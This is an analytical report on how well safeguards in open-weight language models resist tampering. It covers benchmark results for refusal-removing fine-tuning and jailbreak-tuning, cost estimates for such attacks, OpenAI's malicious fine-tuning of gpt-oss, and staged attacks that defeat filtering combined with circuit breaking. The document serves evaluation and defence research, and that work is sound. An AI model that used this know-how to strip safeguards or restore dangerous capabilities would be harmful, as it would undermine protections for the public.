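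A defended model's general capability should also be measured before any attack. The released TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the same Llama 3 model without TAR. Guessing would score roughly 10%, so TAR removed about three quarters of the score above chance. Part of the loss came from the answer format, because the model failed to name an option by its letter in 22% of responses. When another language model graded the answers more leniently, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was not due to format.

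A model's ability can also distort the measure of harm. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model scores lower than a more capable one that refuses equally often. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama 3 chat models often scored higher than their base models after the attacks. Both refused at similar rates, but the chat models wrote better answers. A low score can therefore come from a strong safeguard or a weak model, and researchers also need the refusal rate to tell which.

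### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply these checks to many models in the same way. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training.

The researchers attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks trained the model on harmless text, to imitate accidental damage. Three trained it on harmful examples, in French in one case. Another three, which they call forms of jailbreak-tuning, taught the model to comply when a request was framed in a certain way. The ninth altered the internal values that represent the prompt, without changing the weights.

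For each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, software ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones, for a total of 6,720 trials. The researchers discarded any trial that broke the utility constraint and kept the most harmful of the rest. They didn't search for better settings for the ninth attack because it took seven to eight times the resources to run, so its milder results are weaker evidence of resistance.

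None of the 21 models withstood the full set of attacks. After its most damaging attack, every model had a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models, but the other attacks with harmful examples were nearly as damaging. The six attacks of this kind had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models. In a smaller experiment, models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.93, so greater size did not help.

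TAR had the best result among the defended models, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than that of undefended Llama 3. This reduction is hard to attribute entirely to the safeguard, because the TAR model was much less capable before the attack, which by itself lowers the score. The utility constraint doesn't correct for this, since it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack. An attacked TAR model could satisfy the constraint with an MMLU-Pro score of little more than 16%.

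If scores vary partly by chance, the highest score from 40 trials will tend to be a little too high. An attacker can keep the best of the 40 models, but part of its score may be luck in the grading. Repeating the best attack with new seeds and scoring it on new questions would show how much of the score was luck. Correcting for this is unlikely to change the main finding, because the scores are so high across different attacks and models.

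### Weak attacks and strong ones

The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models: Llama 3 with chat training, Llama 3 without it, and Qwen3-8B. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on both chat models. Two others reduced Llama 3's MMLU-Pro score from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

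This could be unfair to the designers, several of whom had planned for a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With batches of 16, that is about 1,000 examples, roughly 20 of them harmful. They also tuned the defences, this time searching for the settings that best resisted the weakened attack.

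Under these conditions, some defences looked good. Booster, a method that trains a model so that a single training step on harmful data improves its harmful answers as little as possible, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A variant of TAR lowered Llama 3's score from 0.39 to 0.22. But under full-strength attacks on the same defended models, every score was at least 0.82.

Both results measure resistance, but to different attackers. A company that sells fine-tuning can screen its customers' data, so a customer may have to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, whereas someone with an open-weight model can train on only harmful examples. Booster's score of 0.07 is relevant to the company, but it is no evidence that an open-weight release would be safe.

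Rebuilding other people's defences can also cause error, because a copy may be weaker than the original. The TAR variant in this experiment came from another group's software and simulated one attack step, while the original simulates 64. Labelling this variant TAR in a comparison would underrate the original. Hossain and colleagues checked each of their copies against earlier results. They found no benefit from one defence even when they used its designers' own software.

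### How Triplet lost its lead

TamperBench's results changed when its attacks became stronger. The earlier version of the paper named Triplet as probably the most robust defence that also preserved general ability. Triplet extends circuit breaking by pushing the activations for different harmful requests close together, so that the model cannot tell them apart well enough to give a detailed answer.

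The current version calls the method contrastive representation learning (CRL) and finds that it gives almost no protection against malicious attacks. The average score is 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst-case score is 0.87 with it and 0.88 without. CRL still has some benefit for harmless fine-tuning, where the average is 0.26 with it and 0.35 without.

The most likely reason is a change in the training data. In the earlier version, the basic attacks used 64 harmful examples, and jailbreak-tuning used 5,000 examples, of which about 100 (2%) were harmful. In the current version, each attack meant to be malicious uses 1,350 examples, all harmful. The researchers made this change to jailbreak-tuning because an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't need to hide harmful data. They had already seen the best scores rise from about 0.63 to about 0.70 when they increased the number of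 harmful examples in one attack on Llama 3.1 from 64 to 3,000.

Triplet's designers built it to resist harmful prompts and disturbed activations, so its failure against fine-tuning doesn't contradict their claims. But the earlier ranking still appears on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation that helped build TamperBench. Its page for Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, lists the paper with a February 2026 summary that describes Triplet as the strongest defence of its kind.

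### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench compares models before and after an attack, which leaves out how long each safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that includes this. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions it gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and average the product over the attack:

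score = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

where t is the current step and T is the last one. They call this the tamper resistance integral. Their formula omits the division by T, but their published scores are all below 1, which implies it.

Suppose two models both begin with a safety of 0.70 and a capability of 0.60, for a product of 0.42. Both end with a safety of 0.30 and the same capability, for a product of 0.18. A comparison of the start and the end would rate them equally. But if one collapses at step 100 and the other at step 400, their scores are

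(100 × 0.42 + 400 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.228

(400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.372

The second model gets a much better score because it resisted the attack for longer. Multiplying at each step also stops a model from scoring well by being safe but broken early in the attack and useful but unsafe later.

The next table gives seven of the 11 published scores. "None" means that the model had no defence designed to resist tampering.

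| Model | Added defence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | TAR | 0.145 |

The two best models have no such defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may owe its robustness to carefully prepared training data, which could have had an effect similar to filtering. But a model can also score well because it never learned much biology, for whatever reason. That may make it safer to release, but its score is not evidence that a safeguard resists tampering.

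A more basic flaw in the safety measure is that it rewards ignorance of every kind. A model that guessed at every question would get about 75% of the dangerous ones wrong and 25% of the ordinary ones right, for a score of about 0.19. A capable model that answered 70% of the dangerous questions and 65% of the ordinary ones correctly would score about the same (0.195), even though it may be dangerous and the guessing model is useless.

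TAR's result shows the flaw. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly, when random guessing should get about 25% right. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, as Hossain and colleagues observed on MMLU-Pro. Its average capability of 0.144 is also below chance. Dahlgren and Muhamed report two overall scores for this model, 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. It comes last either way, but the discrepancy is larger than several of the gaps between other models.

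Small gaps in the ranking also mean little because a model's score can change with the attack's batch size. When the researchers attacked Llama 3.1 with batches of four instead of eight, its score fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They call this stable because the scores of the 11 models cover a much wider range. But the change would move Llama 3.1 from just behind latent adversarial training to below circuit breaking. Latent adversarial training's lead of 0.005 over undefended Llama 3.1 is therefore not evidence that it works, especially since the defended model is Llama 3.

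All the attacks used one learning rate and stopped at 500 steps. That stopping point especially favours TAR, because its designers' own repeated runs began to diverge only after it. The length of the attack also affects how much endurance counts towards the score. If the two models in the example were attacked for 5,000 steps, their scores would be 0.185 and 0.199, and the clear difference between them would almost disappear. Scores from attacks of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and publishing the whole curve would be more useful than any single average.

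### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Both the WMDP-Bio score and any safety measure built on it assume that correct answers show knowledge. A simple model shows how much it matters that always choosing the longest option earns 46%. If a language model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)g

so that

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 70% implies that the model can answer 60% of the questions from knowledge if it guesses at random on the rest, but only 44% if it can use the shortcut of choosing long answers. At a score of 46%, the estimates are 28% and zero. An attack that raises a model's accuracy from 25% to 46% may therefore have restored a good deal of knowledge, or only the use of the shortcut. The formula assumes that the shortcut works equally well on questions the model can and can't answer from knowledge, which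 may not be exactly true.

O'Brien and colleagues used a completion test that reduces this problem. Their filtered models scored close to chance on it, but about 10 points above chance on multiple choice, even with the most easily guessed questions excluded. A model can therefore score that far above chance on multiple choice with little or no dangerous knowledge.

### A model that never saw the material

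The filtered models in that experiment can also serve as a comparison for other safeguards, as did the control that Chen and colleagues attacked alongside their unlearned models. Any improvement in the comparison model must come from the attack itself, through new facts, practice with the question format or better guessing.

Suppose a model scores 70% before unlearning, 25% after it, and 55% after an attack. It seems to have recovered 30 of the 45 points it lost. But if the same attack raises the comparison model from 25% to 45%, hidden knowledge isn't needed to explain 20 of those 30 points. Only the remaining 10 are evidence that unlearning left some knowledge in the model.

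The comparison shows whether fine-tuning restored old knowledge or taught new knowledge. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how capable it becomes, and for that purpose a result of 55% is equally worrying in either case. The comparison still helps with the decision because it shows how much an attacker could achieve with a model that had no dangerous knowledge to recover.

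Such comparisons are rare because they usually require a second pretraining run, which few researchers can afford for a large model. A smaller or older model is a poor substitute, since it may learn at a different speed for unrelated reasons. If the knowledge can be split into independent facts, Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts works without a second model.

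## Why is resisting thousands of steps considered a minimal standard?

Resisting thousands of steps is a minimal standard because that much fine-tuning costs an attacker very little. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights for 10,000 steps takes about nine hours on one rented GPU and costs roughly $25 to $30. Once one person has done this and shared the result, everyone else can download it. A safeguard that withstands this much training can still prevent accidents, but lasting protection against a determined attacker has to come from something other than the price of computing, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data.

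### From steps to dollars

A common estimate of the arithmetic operations C in a training run is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six.

O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used 305 million tokens, so

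6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

An Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for training, can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of that, partly because the chip is sometimes idle while data is moved to it. At 40% of the maximum, the attack takes about 8.9 hours.

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers of smaller cloud companies were paying $2.74 per hour to rent an H100 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, the attack would cost between $24 and $31.

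The next table shows the same calculation for other budgets, assuming the same model and about 30,500 tokens per step, which is the average if the attack took the full 10,000 steps.

| Steps | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 million | 0.0001% | 51 seconds | 4 to 5 cents |
| 500 | 15 million | 0.003% | 27 minutes | $1.20 to $1.60 |
| 10,000 | 305 million | 0.055% | 8.9 hours | $24 to $31 |
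| 180,000 | 5.5 billion | 1% | 160 hours | $440 to $560 |
| 18 million | 550 billion | 100% | 16,000 hours | $44,000 to $56,000 |

The last row of the table gives a rough check on the 40% assumption. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 15,600 GPU-hours for training one of their models, close to the table's 16,000, so the assumption is reasonable if their GPUs were about as fast as an H100.

The table also shows that the longest tests cover little of the possible range. Full pretraining costs about 1,800 times as much as the 10,000-step attack, and the published tests provide almost no evidence about attackers spending amounts in between. Even an attack as long as 1% of pretraining, or about 180,000 steps, would cost less than many laptops.

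These figures leave out some costs. Full fine-tuning of a model this size normally needs more memory than one H100 has, so the attacker would rent several for a shorter time or use LoRA. A careful attacker would also try different settings. Forty full-length trials, the number that Hossain and colleagues ran for each attack on each model, would cost about $1,000 to $1,250. Attacking a larger model would also cost more, about $250 to $320 per attack for one with 70 billion weights, although many recent large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the cost.

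Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The calculation supports their cost estimate. The attack would take hours on one GPU, but an attacker who rented 16 GPUs and gave each GPU one passage from every batch could finish in a little over half an hour, at about the same total cost if the work divided evenly.

### What OpenAI tried on gpt-oss

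Some attackers could spend far more than $31. OpenAI considered such an attacker before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget of $1 million or more, and who can collect specialised data but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. At $2.74 an hour, $1 million buys about 365,000 GPU-hours, enough to run the 10,000-step attack about 41,000 times.

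Most attacks in earlier sections train a model to copy example answers. OpenAI's researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. They used the same training system the company uses for its own reasoning models, and called the whole approach malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in computer security.

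For biology, the researchers let the model use a web browser during training because browsing had helped earlier OpenAI models on similar tests. The training questions came from public collections, OpenAI's own collections, and another model. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

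OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model, that did not refuse. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by a single point. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models performed about equally on average. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology therefore depends on OpenAI's internal tests.

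Training in computer security achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver exploits a deliberately planted weakness to find hidden text. Its score on a separate set of professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Every model failed every multi-step task in simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

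Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the difference. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In computer security, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and the trained model didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon, which a short period of specialised training is unlikely to fix.

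They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from three Chinese developers. On most biology tests, at least one of these already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, and OpenAI considered this when it decided to release the model.

That comparison favours gpt-oss because the researchers did not give the other models the same training. The others' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores, so gpt-oss may have added even less than it seemed to. How capable an altered gpt-oss could become is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and that their tool-use software was simple. They also didn't pretrain the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

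Some evidence suggests that such pretraining would not have helped much. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on biology. However, they may differ in many other ways, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so this result is weak evidence about thorough filtering.

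METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the outsiders OpenAI asked to comment on the method. It examined how OpenAI had tested whether an altered gpt-oss could reach the High level, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, so they are not a second-party test.

A step count measures how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, while a test like OpenAI's measures how capable the model is once the safeguard is gone. If almost anyone can afford thousands of steps, that capability matters more in deciding whether to release the model.

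### If compute is not the obstacle

An attacker also needs training data, expertise and a way to check the result. How hard each is to get depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining data is a serious obstacle. It isn't for removing refusals, because a few dozen examples can be enough. Teaching a filtered model an entire dangerous subject is harder. WMDP's producers spent $200,000 on its datasets and tests, more than 6,000 times the computing cost of the 10,000-step attack. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Even OpenAI's computer security data contained no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software. But OpenAI had a model produce some of its biology data, so such data may become easier to obtain as models improve.

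The expertise required also varies. Reinforcement learning with browsers and other tools takes considerable skill, while ordinary fine-tuning takes much less. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its 2025 assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is reasonable for most individual users, but a user without this expertise can still download a model that an expert has already altered.

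Some attackers don't need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports two such attacks on three open-weight models, including one with a safeguard meant to make the model destroy itself under harmful training. One attack combined malicious instructions with a supplied beginning to the answer, and the other suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal. Harmful answers increased substantially, even in models with safeguards designed against fine-tuning. For such models, the number of training steps a safeguard survives overstates how hard it is to get a harmful answer. That number may still be a fair measure of how hard it is to restore missing knowledge, because neither attack teaches the model anything.

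An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can easily check the result, because the model either answers or doesn't. Checking whether its answers are correct is harder. For one biology test, OpenAI had people with doctorates write down procedures from their own laboratory work, then had 12 independent experts answer questions about those procedures to set a human baseline. A novice without expert help could easily mistake a fluent wrong answer for a right one.

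Attackers in computer security can check their results more easily, since an attempt to break into a program visibly succeeds or fails. They can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once if given 367 attempts at each. Someone searching for weaknesses in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

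The evidence is good that data and expertise matter little for removing refusals, but weaker that they matter a great deal for teaching dangerous knowledge. The claim that answers are hard to check is mostly inferred from how hard it was to build the tests. None of these studies observed real attackers.

### What developers report

Few developers have published tests of what their models can do after such changes. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for the ten most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, counting one family per developer. Six developers at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues also checked a separate group of image and video generators, chosen because people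 often use them to make deepfakes, and found no tests of altered versions in their documentation.

These counts stop in October 2025 and cover only what developers published. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them. In April 2026, Meta announced safety reports that would include its evaluation results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations of its tests. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the documentation for an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among the subjects of its safety work.

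For an open-weight model, such a list is informative only if readers also know which version the developer tested. A report on the released gpt-oss alone would have been accurate, but that version scored zero on the written biology questions, so readers would not have learned what someone with the weights could do.

Casper and colleagues say that nobody has yet established a standard procedure for these tests, and their review mentions no law, technical standard or safety institute that sets an attack budget. Hossain and colleagues also wrote in February 2026 that there was no standard approach to measuring tamper resistance. Until there is one, two developers can each claim that their model resists tampering after tests whose attack budgets differ a thousandfold.

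A budget set in dollars would need regular revision because GPU prices change. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the price of an H100 as $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. The 10,000-step attack would have cost about $59 at the earlier price and $25 at the later one. A share of pretraining is a steadier unit, since the attack's share would have stayed the same. But 1% of pretraining costs very little for a small model and can cost a great deal for a leading one.

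### One attack, many copies

An attacker who alters an open-weight model can share the new version, so the work of an attack has to be done only once. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already lists more than 6,000 models altered by one method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

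The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the creator of one program for removing refusals said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. This is his own count, and it may overlap with the other one. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one person can download a model repeatedly.

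Even so, the figures show how little the cost of one attack matters once people share the results. The 3,500 models were downloaded 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 each. If each model had cost $31 to make, that would be less than one cent per download. At $560, the cost of 1% of pretraining, it would be 15 cents.

Most of these users probably have no harmful purpose, and removing a filtered model's refusals doesn't teach it the filtered subject. For such a model, the relevant step count is the number needed to teach it that subject. The figures don't show whether anyone shares models with dangerous knowledge restored. Casper and colleagues do report serious harm from altered image generators, which have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

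### Do small barriers matter?

A safeguard that costs $30 to remove can still be worth having. Its clearest benefit is protection against accidents. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to defeat the safeguard and won't keep training until it fails. If the firm trains for 2,000 steps, a safeguard that reliably survives 10,000 steps of such training is enough. Copies with the safeguard removed don't affect the firm, because it has no reason to use them.

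The benefit against casual misuse is less certain. Many people who would type a harmful request into a chatbot would not rent a GPU, collect data and train a model for nine hours, but they don't have to if someone else has shared an altered version. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already available, so a barrier of this size probably stops few people who are willing to search. It may stop more people from getting dangerous knowledge, because fewer people have both the data and a reason to restore that knowledge to a model, and hosting sites can remove the models they find. However, Casper and colleagues note that these sites can struggle to identify models that break their rules.

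Another defence of modest safeguards is that a model's risk depends on how much it adds to what people can already get. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, strengthening the safeguards on a new one achieves little. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, since a company can do little to limit misuse once the weights are public. On this view, releasing gpt-oss was acceptable even though its refusals were easy to remove, because an attacker who removed them gained little that other open-weight models did not already offer.

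The weakness of this argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. If five developers in turn release models that each score three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, each can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the best available score has risen by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model would be regardless of what else is available.

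Absolute risk is also why cheap attacks may matter more in future than they did for gpt-oss. An altered gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High level, so the release did not depend on its safeguards surviving. Wallace and colleagues think that if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach that level. A developer that wanted to release such a model could no longer argue that removing its safeguards would do little harm, so safeguards that can be removed for $30 would not be enough.

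## What would combined techniques have to show?

Combined techniques would have to show that an attacker who has disabled one safeguard still has a lot of work to do. No published combination has shown this in a long attack. The best-tested one, data filtering with circuit breaking, resists more kinds of attack than either method alone, but it fails when an attacker fine-tunes the model and then supplies documents in the prompt. A newer combination made models up to 20 times harder to teach than filtering alone did, but the computing for a successful attack would still have cost about three cents.

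### Filtering with circuit breaking

A model that has never learned a subject can still read about it in its prompt. To measure how much this weakens filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They wanted questions that experts could answer unaided and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions (closed-book) and once with the abstracts in the prompt (open-book).

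The filtered models did well on the open-book test, where the prompt contained the answer, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, made models less likely to answer correctly on this test. It had the same effect in filtered models, so the combination covers one of filtering's main weaknesses, which is that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt.

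Circuit breaking also helped filtered models resist two other attacks that leave the weights unchanged. One puts 16 solved questions in the prompt, and the other disturbs the model's activations. O'Brien and colleagues report that, against fine-tuning, the combination was at most slightly better than filtering alone. This would be expected if fine-tuning soon disables circuit breaking, so that only filtering still protects the model. They published these comparisons as charts without exact scores, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

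They then tried a staged attack, fine-tuning each model before giving it the open-book test. Every defence failed, including the combination, whose two parts probably failed one after the other. Fine-tuning removes circuit breaking (even training on encyclopaedia text can do this), and the filtered model can then read the answer in the abstract it is given. The attacker never has to do the slow part of attacking a filtered model, which is teaching it the missing biology.

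It's less clear how much this attack would help someone in practice. The test supplies the exact abstract that contains the answer, whereas a useful assistant would have to find the right documents and combine them. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can search for such documents could read them without the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than non-experts, so a model ignorant of a subject may also be worse at researching it. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering keeps some of its value even after a staged attack, but they still consider tamper-resistant protection against retrieval an unsolved problem.

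O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by training on false information, but neither version of the text they used worked. One contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content so thoroughly with school-level cell biology that it made little sense. The researchers suspect this failed partly because altering each document separately did not teach a coherent set of false beliefs. They also tried training on answers that complied with harmful requests but were incompetent, which was largely ineffective too.

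### When two defences add up

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an attacker needs 50 steps to restore a capability in an undefended model, and either of two defences raises this to 500. With both in place, the total depends on how they work:

- If both defences depend on the same obstacle, such as unstable updates at the start of training, an attacker who gets past it defeats both. The total is still about 500 steps.
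- If the attacker has to undo one and then the other, the total is about 1,000.
- If each makes every training step a tenth as effective, for unrelated reasons, the total is 50 × 10 × 10 = 5,000.

The total could also be below 500 if one defence interferes with the other. Testing the defences separately would give the same two results in every case, so only testing them together can distinguish the cases.

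Defences can also complement each other by stopping different attacks, as filtering and circuit breaking do. This helps against an attacker who tries only one method, but if the attacker can use several in turn, the second defence must still make the attack harder after the first is gone. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a defence based on deception, similarly distinguishes defences that only make a model's refusals harder to remove from those that still limit what an attacker can extract once the refusals are gone.

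Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two defences that face the same inputs. They studied safeguards against harmful prompts, most of them outside the model, so only the logic carries over to fine-tuning. If an attack gets past one defence with probability p₁ and past the other with probability p₂, it gets past both with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

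where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each defence lets through 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, 4% get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 12%, and if they always fail together it is 20%, so the second defence adds nothing.

The researchers tested seven safeguards, mainly on a model from 2023. In every comparison precise enough to judge, attacks succeeded against the full set more often than predicted from tests of each safeguard separately. The full set also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. A combination can therefore be both weaker and less useful than the results for its parts suggest.

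Some defences do protect better in combination. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports two defences for models that process images and text. The defences failed on almost entirely different attacks, and using both lowered attack success from 72% to 55% without increasing refusals of harmless requests. However, these attacks too were prompts rather than fine-tuning.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the largest gain yet from combining methods against fine-tuning. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of them to make the model worse at medicine while it learned everything else.

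Their filter removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. In the main experiments, the model trained normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L_general

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical

where θ, η and ∇L are the weights, the learning rate and the gradient of the loss. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The factor c sets the strength of suppression and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

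To compare methods, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also applied RMU to the filtered models after pretraining, using as much medical text as suppression had used. The table shows how many tokens each attack took, in millions.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
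|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, adding suppression to filtering made the attack about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, while adding RMU made it only 1.5 times as long. Both used the same amount of medical text, so adding a second method helped much more during pretraining (suppression) than afterwards (RMU). The methods also differ, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

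The gain hardly affected how well the largest model predicted general text. It somewhat reduced knowledge of biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, though less than RMU did. At the smallest size, they also tested suppression without filtering. This still lengthened the attack, but combining the two gave more resistance for the same loss of general ability.

One of their side experiments shows that a score before the attack is a poor guide to how well suppression will withstand it. Training software keeps running averages of past updates, and the researchers normally kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When they shared the averages in a 113-million-weight model, suppression seemed far stronger before the attack. The loss on medical papers was 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 higher when the averages were separate.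 But nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few attack steps, and the full attack took about as long in both cases.

All the protected models eventually matched the unfiltered one. The largest did so after 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining. That much training costs about three cents at the GPU prices in the previous section. The attack on Deep Ignorance used 0.055% of pretraining, but on a much larger model.

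The numbers may be small partly because of how success was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style before it learns much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi therefore also tested the models on medical questions, and continued the attacks on the two largest model sizes to 0.08% of pretraining. The suppressed models were worse at medicine than the filtered ones throughout. By the end, however, they were no worse than models trained with token filtering alone, which removes medical words from inside documents. The researchers have not yet combined suppression with token filtering. They pretrained each model only once, so the results could vary between runs.

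Unlearning followed by distillation is another combination that works better than either technique alone, since distillation alone would copy the unwanted ability into the new model. Lee and colleagues found that the resistance this combination gave depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In their arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. A method that trains the model to be uncertain about the unwanted skills left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and distilling that teacher gave more resistance than distilling the RMU one.

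### Four proposals for stronger training

Casper and colleagues suggest four ways to improve tamper-resistant training. Most of the evidence for and against them comes from other studies.

They suggest training models for longer to resist attacks. TAR offers some support, since models trained against longer simulated attacks resisted real ones for longer. The main objection is the amount of computing required. Simulating 10,000 attack steps in each of TAR's 750 rounds, instead of 64, would take 7.5 million steps. If each step used as much text as those in the attack on Deep Ignorance, that would be about 40% of the computing needed to pretrain one of those models. Longer training might also further damage general abilities, which TAR already harms severely.

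Starting this training during pretraining might work better, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this, but they don't show that a developer should start as early as possible. In their 521-million-weight model, the attack took 13.5 times as long as it did with filtering alone when suppression began at the start of pretraining, and 16 times as long when the same number of suppression steps began 60% of the way through. The early start did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, so a developer would have to choose between limiting that damage and resisting the attack for longer. This approach also can't protect existing models, and correcting a mistake may require another pretraining run.

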